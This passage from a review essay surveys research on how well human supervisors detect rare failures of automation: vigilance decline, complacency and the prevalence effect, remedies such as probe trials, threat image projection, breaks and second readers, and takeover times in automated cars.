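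The cause matters because a second task could help a watcher who has too little to do but harm one who is depleted and needs rest.

### Complacency when the automation usually works

Mackworth's participants had no automation to rely on. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which automation did most of the watching. The participants, who were not pilots, worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while the automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. If it missed one, the participant had to notice and correct it.

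The experimenters varied how steadily the automation performed. In the *constant* condition, it handled the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. In the *variable* condition, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The automation was equally reliable on average in both conditions, but participants caught only about 33% of the malfunctions it missed in the constant condition, compared with about 82% in the variable condition. Gouraud and colleagues report that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they did the gauge task manually.

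People apparently stop checking a machine closely once it has behaved the same way for long enough, while changes in its performance give them a reason to keep looking. In a further experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and the effect disappeared. Boredom is therefore an unlikely cause, since watching only the gauges is the duller job. The tracking and fuel tasks needed constant attention, which participants seem to have taken from the task the machine was handling.

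A low detection rate does not prove that operators checked less than they should have. When they have three tasks to do, looking at the automated gauges less often may be sensible. Gouraud and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when they had automation. Those studies support the idea that attention moves elsewhere, but we can't call the shift excessive without working out how often the operators should have looked.

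The automation in that experiment missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, which is terrible by industrial standards, so the results may reveal little about machines that rarely fail. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. Only about half of the participants who also had the other tasks to do noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early.

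So frequent failures did not cause the poor detection in 1993. The later design measures the detection rate less precisely, however, because each participant provides only a single yes or no. Even one failure in half an hour is also far more frequent than in the systems that Gouraud and colleagues have in mind, which fail once in ten million hours. Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the experience of supervising such a system. They can only show that people start to relax after a system has performed well for a few minutes, which makes it hard to believe that they would stay alert through years of good performance.

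### Missing targets because they are rare

In the vigilance experiments, detection got worse over time. In a separate line of research, researchers vary how often targets appear, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. This *prevalence effect* occurs even when each image stays on the screen until the person answers.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see in the last condition, so rarity alone made people four times as likely to miss them.

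People who search for rare targets seem to give up sooner and declare the image clear, besides wanting more evidence before calling an item a target. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, found signs of early quitting among 141 students who looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. They scored the students by subtracting the percentage of false alarms from the percentage of targets found. The score dropped from 56 to 40 when the share of displays with a target went from 50% to 10%. Students who spent longer on the empty displays did much better at finding the rare targets.

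People differed widely in how well they found rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite an earlier experiment with 40 participants in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study, five measures, including visual memory and performance when targets were common, together accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. They suggest that employers could use such tests to select searchers, but they describe the work as largely exploratory. They would still need to show that the tests predict performance on the job.

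Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in 2007. If the answer is nearly always "no target", people may press that button out of habit just as they spot a target. When they let participants correct their last answer, the prevalence effect disappeared. But other researchers who allowed corrections still found the effect, and Mitroff also reported it in a later study. Slips of the finger may account for some misses in fast and simple tasks, but not for most misses.

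The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues is the best evidence on whether rarity affects sensitivity or criterion. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.1. The standard deviation here is the spread between participants, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula for the cut-off on the evidence scale. The change in sensitivity was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which rules out a large average loss of sensitivity but not a small one. This is encouraging because people can move a criterion back, although doing so produces more false alarms. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met the inclusion criteria came with enough data to analyse.

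Feedback after every trial increased the shift by about one standard deviation, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues found no such effect for summaries given at the end of a block of trials, but all six estimates came from one publication, which is too little evidence to conclude that delayed feedback is harmless.

Individual experiments are consistent with this. People watching for road hazards were more reluctant to report them when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. In certain classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite. As one category became rarer, they started to include items they would earlier have left out.

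Most supervisors of automation don't learn after every glance whether they missed something, so experiments that give feedback after every trial may exaggerate how reluctant supervisors become. Caruso and colleagues make this point about applied searches in general.

### From students to working professionals

The experiments probably also make people look better than they would at work because the targets are more common. Caruso and colleagues counted anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence, and most of the conditions they pooled were between 2% and 5%. Peltier and Becker used 10%, but they put the rate of cancer in screening at about 0.3%. At that rate, they would have needed 9,000 displays instead of 270 to show each student the same 27 targets. Researchers use more common targets mainly because students and laboratory time are limited.

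Extrapolating from these experiments to much rarer events is risky. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence between two conditions. If that linear trend held, going from 1% to 0.01% would make almost no difference, because the drop is less than one percentage point. But an ideal observer would need a hundred times as much evidence when the odds of a failure fell a hundredfold. Mitroff and Biggs examined very low rates in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a luggage-screening mobile game. Players missed most of the items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, so performance evidently keeps getting worse below the range that most experiments cover.

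The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Peltier and Becker's students took part for course credit, and missing a letter T harmed nobody. Someone who could lose a patient has a reason to accept more false alarms, while someone who must explain to a manager why the production line stopped has a reason to raise fewer alarms. High stakes don't eliminate the problem, since Mackworth's research began because airmen in a war were missing submarines.

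Studies of professionals suggest that training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found this effect in newly trained airport screeners in 2013, and Evans and colleagues found a similar one in 2011 in laboratory specialists who screen cells for signs of cervical cancer. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in how far their threshold for reporting a target shifted, though this doesn't prove that the two groups are equal. Early laboratory studies with radiologists gave mixed results on whether rarity affected their ability to see an abnormality or their threshold for reporting it.

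Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's 2013 study of breast screening came much closer to ordinary work. They inserted known cancer cases into radiologists' normal workload, where cancers remained very rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. This comparison is more informative than the raw miss rates from the field that Peltier and Becker cite, which reach 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% rate doesn't show how much of the failure was due to rarity, because nobody tested the same screeners with the same bags when targets were common.

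Feedback seems to matter for experts too. In a 2025 experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, experts and novices looked for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. Both groups became more reluctant to report a rare cell when they received feedback after each answer, and neither group changed reliably without it.

Researchers disagree more about whether experienced people also decline less during a watch. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* that attention has biological limits which training and motivation can't reliably overcome. They cite a study in which lifeguards' performance began to decline within five minutes, and experience affected the decline but didn't eliminate it. They also cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes. Sharpe was the lead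 author of both, so they are not independent support.

Some of the evidence that Sharpe and colleagues present is weaker than it looks. The review often found effect sizes above 0.70 on a measure called *partial eta squared*, which they take to mean that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance. But the measure leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes, such as lasting differences between people, so 0.70 does not mean 70% of the total variation. They also mention radiologists after overnight shifts and sailors who had slept badly. Tiredness is a real problem for supervisors, but it differs from losing attention halfway through a watch. Accidents are also more severe in jobs that need constant vigilance, but that may simply be because those jobs are more dangerous.

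Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge the opposing argument that laboratory findings on vigilance may not carry over to real operations, a doubt Robert Mackie raised in 1987. A study of how operators monitor nuclear power plants, published by Mumaw, Roth and colleagues in 2000, supports the view that experienced people can compensate by using their knowledge of the plant and its procedures. An operator who knows what the plant is doing can decide where to look next, whereas Mackworth's participants could only watch the pointer.

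Both sides could be right about different jobs. Sharpe and colleagues limit their strongest claims to work that is passive, prolonged or concerned with rare events. An operator who adjusts equipment, talks to colleagues and plans the next hour is doing a different kind of work, even if the job is called "monitoring".

Practice can also make detection more stable, at least for familiar signals. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which participants practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then did not decline over time, while that of people doing a task that still needed deliberate effort did. Radiologists see enough tumours over a career to develop this kind of skill, but supervisors of a reliable machine may not be able to, because they may never see the same failure twice.

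## Trials of ways to keep a supervisor engaged

Supervisors who almost never see a failure get little practice at spotting one, and they come to expect none. Researchers and employers have tried to change this by planting failures, returning the task to the supervisor for a while, adding breaks or colleagues, and improving the job. Most of the trials involved people searching images, and only a few involved people supervising a machine.

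### Planting known failures

Probe trials measure detection and may also improve it, because people who see more targets come to expect them. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, such as making them answer more slowly or search in pairs. Peltier and Becker report that only one raised detection. In that one, searchers saw short bursts of images in which targets were common, and they were told after each answer whether they were right.

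*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of those contained one. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, half of them with a target, and gave feedback on the bursts. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless objects hardly changed, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a target. The bursts added 400 images for every 1,000 real ones, and the false alarms took up further time.

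Feedback on ordinary images makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. It probably helped in the bursts because half of it was about real targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that used false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, and the searchers then found more of the rare targets. In a breast-screening task, Kunar and colleagues gave people summaries that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed, and people became too ready to report cancer. If an employer did this, staff would probably lose trust in it once they found out.

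Later studies tried honest bursts, in which targets are briefly common, on professionals. Chen and Howe report that airport screeners and specialists in cervical cancer screening both became more willing to report targets and, unlike the volunteers of 2007, also became better at recognising them. Hopkin summarises the screeners' experiment in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth and rare again in the last, and the improvement carried over to the last set. But Chen and Howe cite other work in which the effect of a burst wore off over a few dozen trials, so a burst at the start of a shift would probably not help for long.

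Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Fifty scattered probes raised detection about as much as a single burst of fifty trials, and both produced very few false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, 81 students found 74.4% of the real targets with probes and 68.7% without them. Adding 50 probes to 150 ordinary displays gave the students a third more work and reduced the number of missed targets by a little under a fifth.

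The probes helped mainly with targets that looked like them. When students searched for either a T or an O and all the probes contained a T, they found more Ts but no more Os than without probes. The more often a target appeared among the probes, the more its detection improved. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the probes. They looked at about as many items with probes as without them, roughly 16 or 17 out of 24.

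This is a serious limitation for people who supervise automation, because an engineer can plant only failures that someone has imagined, and good automation already handles many of those. If the imagined chemical plant regularly simulated a frozen temperature sensor, its operators would probably get better at checking the sensor but not at noticing a clogged pipe. They might even notice the clog later, because they would check the sensor first. Becker and colleagues found no significant loss for targets that never appeared in probes, but their students could look at each display for as long as they liked, unlike an operator in an emergency.

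More varied probes might help. In one of the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. People may therefore learn to look for a category, such as tools, as well as a particular object. Becker and colleagues consider it an open question whether a mixture of guns, knives and bombs would make people better at finding weapons in general. Until someone tests this, a high score on probes is good evidence only about failures similar to the probes.

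Chen and Howe asked whether probes, which they call catch trials, could replace the second reader in breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each X-ray and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe tested an alternative in which only one person did the first reading of each image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The experimenters told participants about the planted images because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

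Volunteers searched for a faint T in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the other. With catch trials they tended to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. In the letter experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, so catch trials probably took longer overall even though both arrangements required the same number of images. With only seven pairs of first readers in each experiment, Chen and Howe could easily have missed a modest benefit. They had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided not to recommend one.

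### Fake threats at airport checkpoints

Airports already use probes on a large scale. *Threat image projection* inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the threat was fake and, if it was, checks the bag again without the inserted picture. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The target was to insert a fake threat into 2.9% of bags.

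Screeners who found more of the fake threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two scores in one set of data and none in another. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic.

A screener's score is only useful after many probes. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least one in ten. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. The standard formula for the reliability of a longer test is

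*r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)*

where *r₁* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is how many times longer the new one is. By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 fake threats and 0.9 takes about 390. A screener would see 390 in roughly 13,000 bags. An operator whose plant simulated one failure a week would need seven and a half years.

It is less clear whether fake threats make screeners better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the United States keeps its performance data secret, which makes the effect hard to check. The European data can't settle the question because all the screeners saw fake threats.

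Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to these scores. This is risky when the score counts only hits, because a screener can raise it by pressing the button more often. Buser and colleagues note that another version of the system, which shows whole images of prepared bags, can also measure false alarms by including bags with no threat.

Rewards can make people more attentive to rare targets, as one would expect from the formula for the best criterion. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) ran an online experiment in which people searched for three targets, some rarer than others. When the rarer targets earned larger rewards, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward, and earlier studies had conflicting results on whether rewards help at all.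 A reward scheme has the same weakness as probes, because an employer can't set a reward for spotting a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Handing the task back for a while

Another remedy is to switch the automation off for a short time and have the supervisor do its task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment, with automation again monitoring the engine gauges. During the first 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed, while others kept the automation throughout. Those who had taken over the task caught significantly more of the automation's failures afterwards than before. It made little difference whether everyone in a group got the task back or only those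 who had been monitoring badly.

Ten minutes of manual control is little time to give up for better monitoring, but the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, and the participants saw the automation fail often. It is hard to know whether an operator would stay alert for weeks after a manual session if nothing went wrong.

The timing of handovers affects how well people perform. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a research survey, describes an experiment in which control switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles, but they had to work harder and prioritize one task over the others, and the experimenters concluded that very short cycles are disruptive. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues compared a car that returned control on a fixed schedule with one that returned it when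 the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better when they could predict the handover. Drivers who are looking away may need to be brought back to the task, but they are also the least ready to steer.

The person could also keep doing part of the task all the time. The same survey describes a simulator study by Mulder and colleagues in which the steering wheel gently pushed towards the automation's target path, but the driver still had to steer. Drivers steered more steadily and safety improved. In another study, drivers kept to their lane better when automation acted only as a backup than when control passed back and forth. These arrangements avoid some of the problems of supervision by automating less of the task, so they suit a driver better than someone overseeing twenty AI agents.

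### Breaks, rotation and a second observer

Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour's rest, so breaks are an obvious remedy. The Swiss research centre CASRA describes in its 2018 newsletter a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The hit rate dropped by 2% at first, then fell faster as the shift went on. CASRA also reports that breaks generally make people faster and more accurate on tasks that require attention. The main drawback is that someone else must watch during the break.

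At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes. This limits how long anyone looks at X-ray images, but the study did not compare rotation schedules, so it doesn't show that 20 minutes is the right interval. Rotation may suit a checkpoint better than a control room, because each bag is a separate case and a screener who has just sat down doesn't need to know what came before. A process operator needs to know what the plant has been doing, and the operators Bainbridge described took a quarter of an hour or more to find out. If operators swapped every 20 minutes, they might spend most of their time catching up.

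In the 2007 experiments, pairs missed about as many rare targets as the better of the two searchers would have missed alone. Chen and Howe explain that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. The same problem occurs with the hard cancers that both a reader and a computer aid miss. A second observer should help a great deal if the two people make different mistakes.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a laboratory breast-screening task by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers. They also cite work by Menneer and colleagues in which misses fell when different people searched for different types of target. Dividing the work this way simplifies each person's task but leaves only one person looking for each kind of failure. In a control room, one operator might watch the process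 while another checks the sensors, and neither would back up the other unless they sometimes swapped. Becker and colleagues warn that even ordinary double reading may be too expensive for many employers.

### Attention reminders in cars

Cars with partial driving automation can't easily detect whether the driver is watching for danger, so they measure a proxy. Around 2017, according to the 2019 survey, most manufacturers relied on the driver's touch or force on the steering wheel or on the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac used a camera to track where the driver was looking. Tesla's system had the most warning stages. After a first message to hold the wheel, the edge of the display began to flash within two seconds, and beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, the car disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow. The hazard lights came on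 at 37 seconds.

Drivers can learn to satisfy such a system. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with the automation on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Over the weeks, they responded more quickly and fewer warnings escalated. Video showed that, around the time of the warnings, they also increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how much time they had before they needed to respond. From the car's log alone, their supervision would have seemed to improve.

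Checking that drivers look at the road is better than checking that they touch the wheel, but it isn't enough either. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag in the lane. The drivers had been given clear instructions about the car's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, and a camera that checks where drivers look would have rated them as attentive. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

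Lockouts give drivers a stronger reason to respond to the warnings, but the easiest way to avoid a lockout is still to respond on time. Lockouts also return control of the car to drivers who have just shown that they weren't paying attention. The 2019 survey describes a study in which Banks and colleagues watched video of people using Tesla's system and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. They suggested that drivers should either drive or not, with no supervising role in between. Fewer than 5% of the studies in the survey recommended avoiding the supervising role, although most of them dealt with other kinds of automation.

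### Making the job worth doing

The remedies so far try to make people better at the job without changing the job itself. *Work design* is the study of how the content and organisation of a job's tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect the people who do it. One model, called SMART, lists five features of good work: it is stimulating, lets people master it and know how well they are doing, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others, and makes demands they can tolerate. Supervising reliable automation tends to do badly on the first two, because little happens and the supervisor seldom finds out whether a decision was right.

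*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with twelve people with experience grading university work. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some said they felt useless, bored or tired. One participant had a better time by looking for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, because those decisions mattered to someone.

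The participants then designed their own screens on paper. They wanted to know what they were responsible for, where the AI was weak, and what difference their corrections made. Several groups clustered or sorted the answers to make borderline or unusual ones easier to find. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it tempted them to grade everything again. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, which would have made the work more sociable.

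Some of these ideas could make oversight worse. Participants proposed checking the AI's least certain answers first, but this would leave its confident mistakes until last. Faas and colleagues warn that an AI with a friendly, human-like character could bias the person checking it, and that more freedom can blur what the person is supposed to do. Overseers also need authority, which good screens can't replace. An overseer who finds an unfair grade but can't change it has little reason to keep looking.

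The workshops are weak evidence about detection. They were small, the participants were students and researchers, and nobody counted how many of the AI's errors they found or tested the paper designs on a new group. The workshops do show how easily people can misunderstand an oversight job, and the complaints about boredom fit what Bainbridge wrote about control rooms. But none of this shows that happier overseers catch more failures. An employer may still have good reason to improve a boring job, and could plant errors before and after the change to see whether detection also improves.

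### Keeping the skill

Even an alert and motivated supervisor needs to be able to do the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

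The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the speed of the decline is worrying. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other changes over those months may explain part of the difference. Some patients have no adenomas, so the detection rate is not the share of adenomas that doctors found. The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change of habit. Doctors who are used to AI pointing out growths may still recognise them as well as ever but search less carefully when it is off.

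The remedy depends on whether people have changed a habit or lost a skill. A change of habit might reverse after a short period of manual work, as it seems to have done in the 1996 flight simulation, while a lost skill would need regular practice with feedback. The colonoscopy study did not test either remedy. Regular sessions without AI would be reasonable to try, but if the AI helps, patients examined in those sessions miss out on that help. Practice on recorded or simulated cases avoids this problem.

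### More effort without better detection

Employers can measure effort much more easily than detection, but more effort often doesn't lead to better detection. In one of the 2007 experiments, searchers received "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. They took longer but were no more accurate. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, suggest that people may have made up their minds and then waited until they could answer without getting a ticket.

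Peltier and Becker tried to make people search more thoroughly by showing them which parts of a picture they had already covered. Students looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded scenes, a tenth of which contained him. Their score was the percentage of targets they found minus the percentage of false alarms. Students scored 64 when the picture brightened wherever they looked, compared with 50 for students without this help. But they scored only 43 when the picture darkened where they had already looked, compared with 57 without the darkening. A version that revealed the picture automatically, piece by piece, also reduced the score. Two other versions, in which students searched for letters, did not change the score, although in one of them students spent about a quarter longer on displays without a target.

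Attention reminders in cars and speeding tickets share a weakness, because drivers can satisfy the reminders and avoid the tickets without looking for failures. Probe trials have the strongest evidence of raising detection, at least for failures that resemble the probes. Short periods of manual control have also raised detection, but in a laboratory where the automation failed often. Rest can restore some of what people lose during a watch, and a second observer helps to the extent that the two people miss different things. Before relying on any of these, an employer could plant a few failures of a kind the staff have never practised on, along with harmless cases, and count the catches and false alarms.

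## Simulator and test-track studies of time and information

Even a rested and motivated supervisor needs enough time and information to respond correctly. Researchers have studied both mainly with automated cars. In a simulator or on a test track, they know exactly when a failure begins, so they can time the driver's response to a fraction of a second. They can also stage a crash without hurting anyone. But most sessions last less than an hour, so drivers don't become as bored or as trusting as they might after months of ownership.

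### The steps of a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) breaks a takeover into stages. The driver perceives a warning or a hazard, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Some stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around.

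Drivers usually put their hands on the wheel early. In a 2014 experiment by Gold and Bengler, drivers who had seven seconds to respond looked at the road after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8. Reaching for the wheel is the same movement whatever has gone wrong, so a driver can do it without knowing anything about the traffic. Choosing between braking and changing lanes is harder because the driver has to know whether the next lane is free and how close the car behind is. A steering-wheel sensor may therefore register a driver as ready before the driver knows what to do.

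Gold had studied the quality of these decisions a year earlier. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in a simulated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen. The experimenters told them that the automation was flawless and would warn them if it needed help. Then the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident, and an alarm sounded. It gave half of the participants five seconds before they would hit the wreck and the other half seven. A smaller group drove the same route by hand without an alarm.

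Drivers given five seconds began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven began after 3.1. The seven-second group used about half of the extra time before braking and kept the other half for the manoeuvre. The faster decisions were generally worse. Three drivers in the five-second group were overwhelmed and either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane happened to be empty, so failing to look caused no collisions.

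The people who had been driving by hand did much better. With seven seconds to respond, their peak acceleration, a measure of how violent the manoeuvre was, averaged 1.8 m/s², compared with 5.7 m/s² for people who had been using automation. Manual drivers averaged 2.9 m/s² even with only five seconds, so two extra seconds evidently did not make up for having ignored the traffic. But after exclusions the experiment had only 28 automated and 13 manual drivers, most of them young, and the difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second automated groups was not significant. The experiment is better evidence that distraction harms a takeover than that seven seconds is safer than five.

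Two seconds is too little time for a driver to take back control safely. In another simulator experiment, people watched a video until the automation handed back control two, five or eight seconds before a hazard. Few of those with two seconds got past it safely, but most of those with five or eight did. *Tunneled In* (2017) repeated the design with 30 drivers who were playing a game on a tablet, and concluded that people doing something active need more time. Reviews have disagreed about how much time is enough. One that Zhang and colleagues describe considered anything under seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

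### Average drivers and slow ones

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with a mean of 2.7. The fastest came from situations that demanded an immediate response, such as braking for a bright red stop sign. The slowest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry.

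Takeover time therefore depends partly on how quickly people can respond and partly on how quickly they think they need to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as a driver might face when leaving a motorway. They asked 26 people in a simulator to take control when prompted, either while monitoring the car or while reading a newspaper. The drivers took much longer than those in earlier studies of emergencies, and reading made their times longer and more variable. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Someone who takes 25 seconds when nothing is wrong could probably act sooner in an emergency, so these times are a poor guide to what people can do under pressure. They are useful for setting how long a car should wait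 after a routine request before it treats the driver as unresponsive.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| A handheld device instead of none | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
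| Other traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s slower |
| A hands-free visual task instead of none | 0.29 s slower |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of no request | 0.58 s faster |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | 1.41 s faster |

Five or fewer studies support the figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration. The effect of practice matters most for interpreting the other figures, because participants often take over several times in one session, whereas an owner's first emergency may come after months without a takeover. The averages probably underestimate that owner's takeover time by about a second.

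The average takeover time is also a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash. Response times have a long tail on the slow side, and Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grows with the average (a correlation of 0.82). Suppose takeover times average three seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a *log-normal distribution*, a lopsided curve with such a tail. Half of the drivers act within 2.7 seconds, but 9% take more than five seconds and 2% take more than seven. Drivers must also act early enough for the car to slow down or change lanes. If that takes three seconds, a driver warned seven seconds ahead must act within four, and a fifth of drivers would be too late. To give 99% of them enough time, the warning would have to come eleven seconds ahead, nearly four times the average takeover time.

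These percentages depend on the assumed spread, and real drivers would react faster if they saw danger approaching. Still, a design based on the average would fail the slower half of its users. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton's team advised designers to consider the whole range for this reason. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times and that their meta-analysis measured how soon people acted, not how well.

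A longer warning requires the car to recognise hazards from farther away, as de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argued in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* At 120 km/h, the car must recognise a hazard 233 metres ahead to give seven seconds' warning, and 333 metres ahead to give ten. They doubted that sensors could do this reliably, and asked why a car that could would not simply brake by itself. The objection is strongest for obstacles in the lane. A car might detect that the road markings have disappeared without being able to determine where to steer, although it could usually still slow down. For roadworks or a motorway exit, which a map can show in advance, de Winter and colleagues saw no reason to limit the warning to five or seven seconds when 20 or more would be possible.

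In their view, researchers keep using five to seven seconds of warning partly because it is convenient. With less warning, some participants crash, which spoils the measurements, and with more, response times vary too much to compare. De Winter and Stanton had taken part in this research themselves, and they admitted that they might be judging it with hindsight. In more recent simulator studies, the car sets the warning time by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. A buffer of about five or six seconds worked best. A fleet could use this method only for hazards that its cars can foresee.

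### Looking at a hazard without responding

In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though they saw the hazard and had enough time to respond. The researchers concluded that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, which a driver can lack even with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

Waiting for the automation to brake can seem reasonable at first. For example, a car might be travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, towards a stationary vehicle 100 metres away, and need 25 metres to stop under hard braking. A manual driver knows that the car will not slow down by itself, and one who takes two seconds to brake stops 35 metres short of the vehicle. A supervising driver has seen the automation brake smoothly for other vehicles, always starting about 60 metres away, so for the first two seconds the driver cannot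 tell whether the car is about to brake or has not detected the obstacle. If the driver then needs one second to realise that the car is not braking and another to press the pedal, only 20 metres remain. The driver crashes despite watching the obstacle throughout and reacting to the failure in two seconds.

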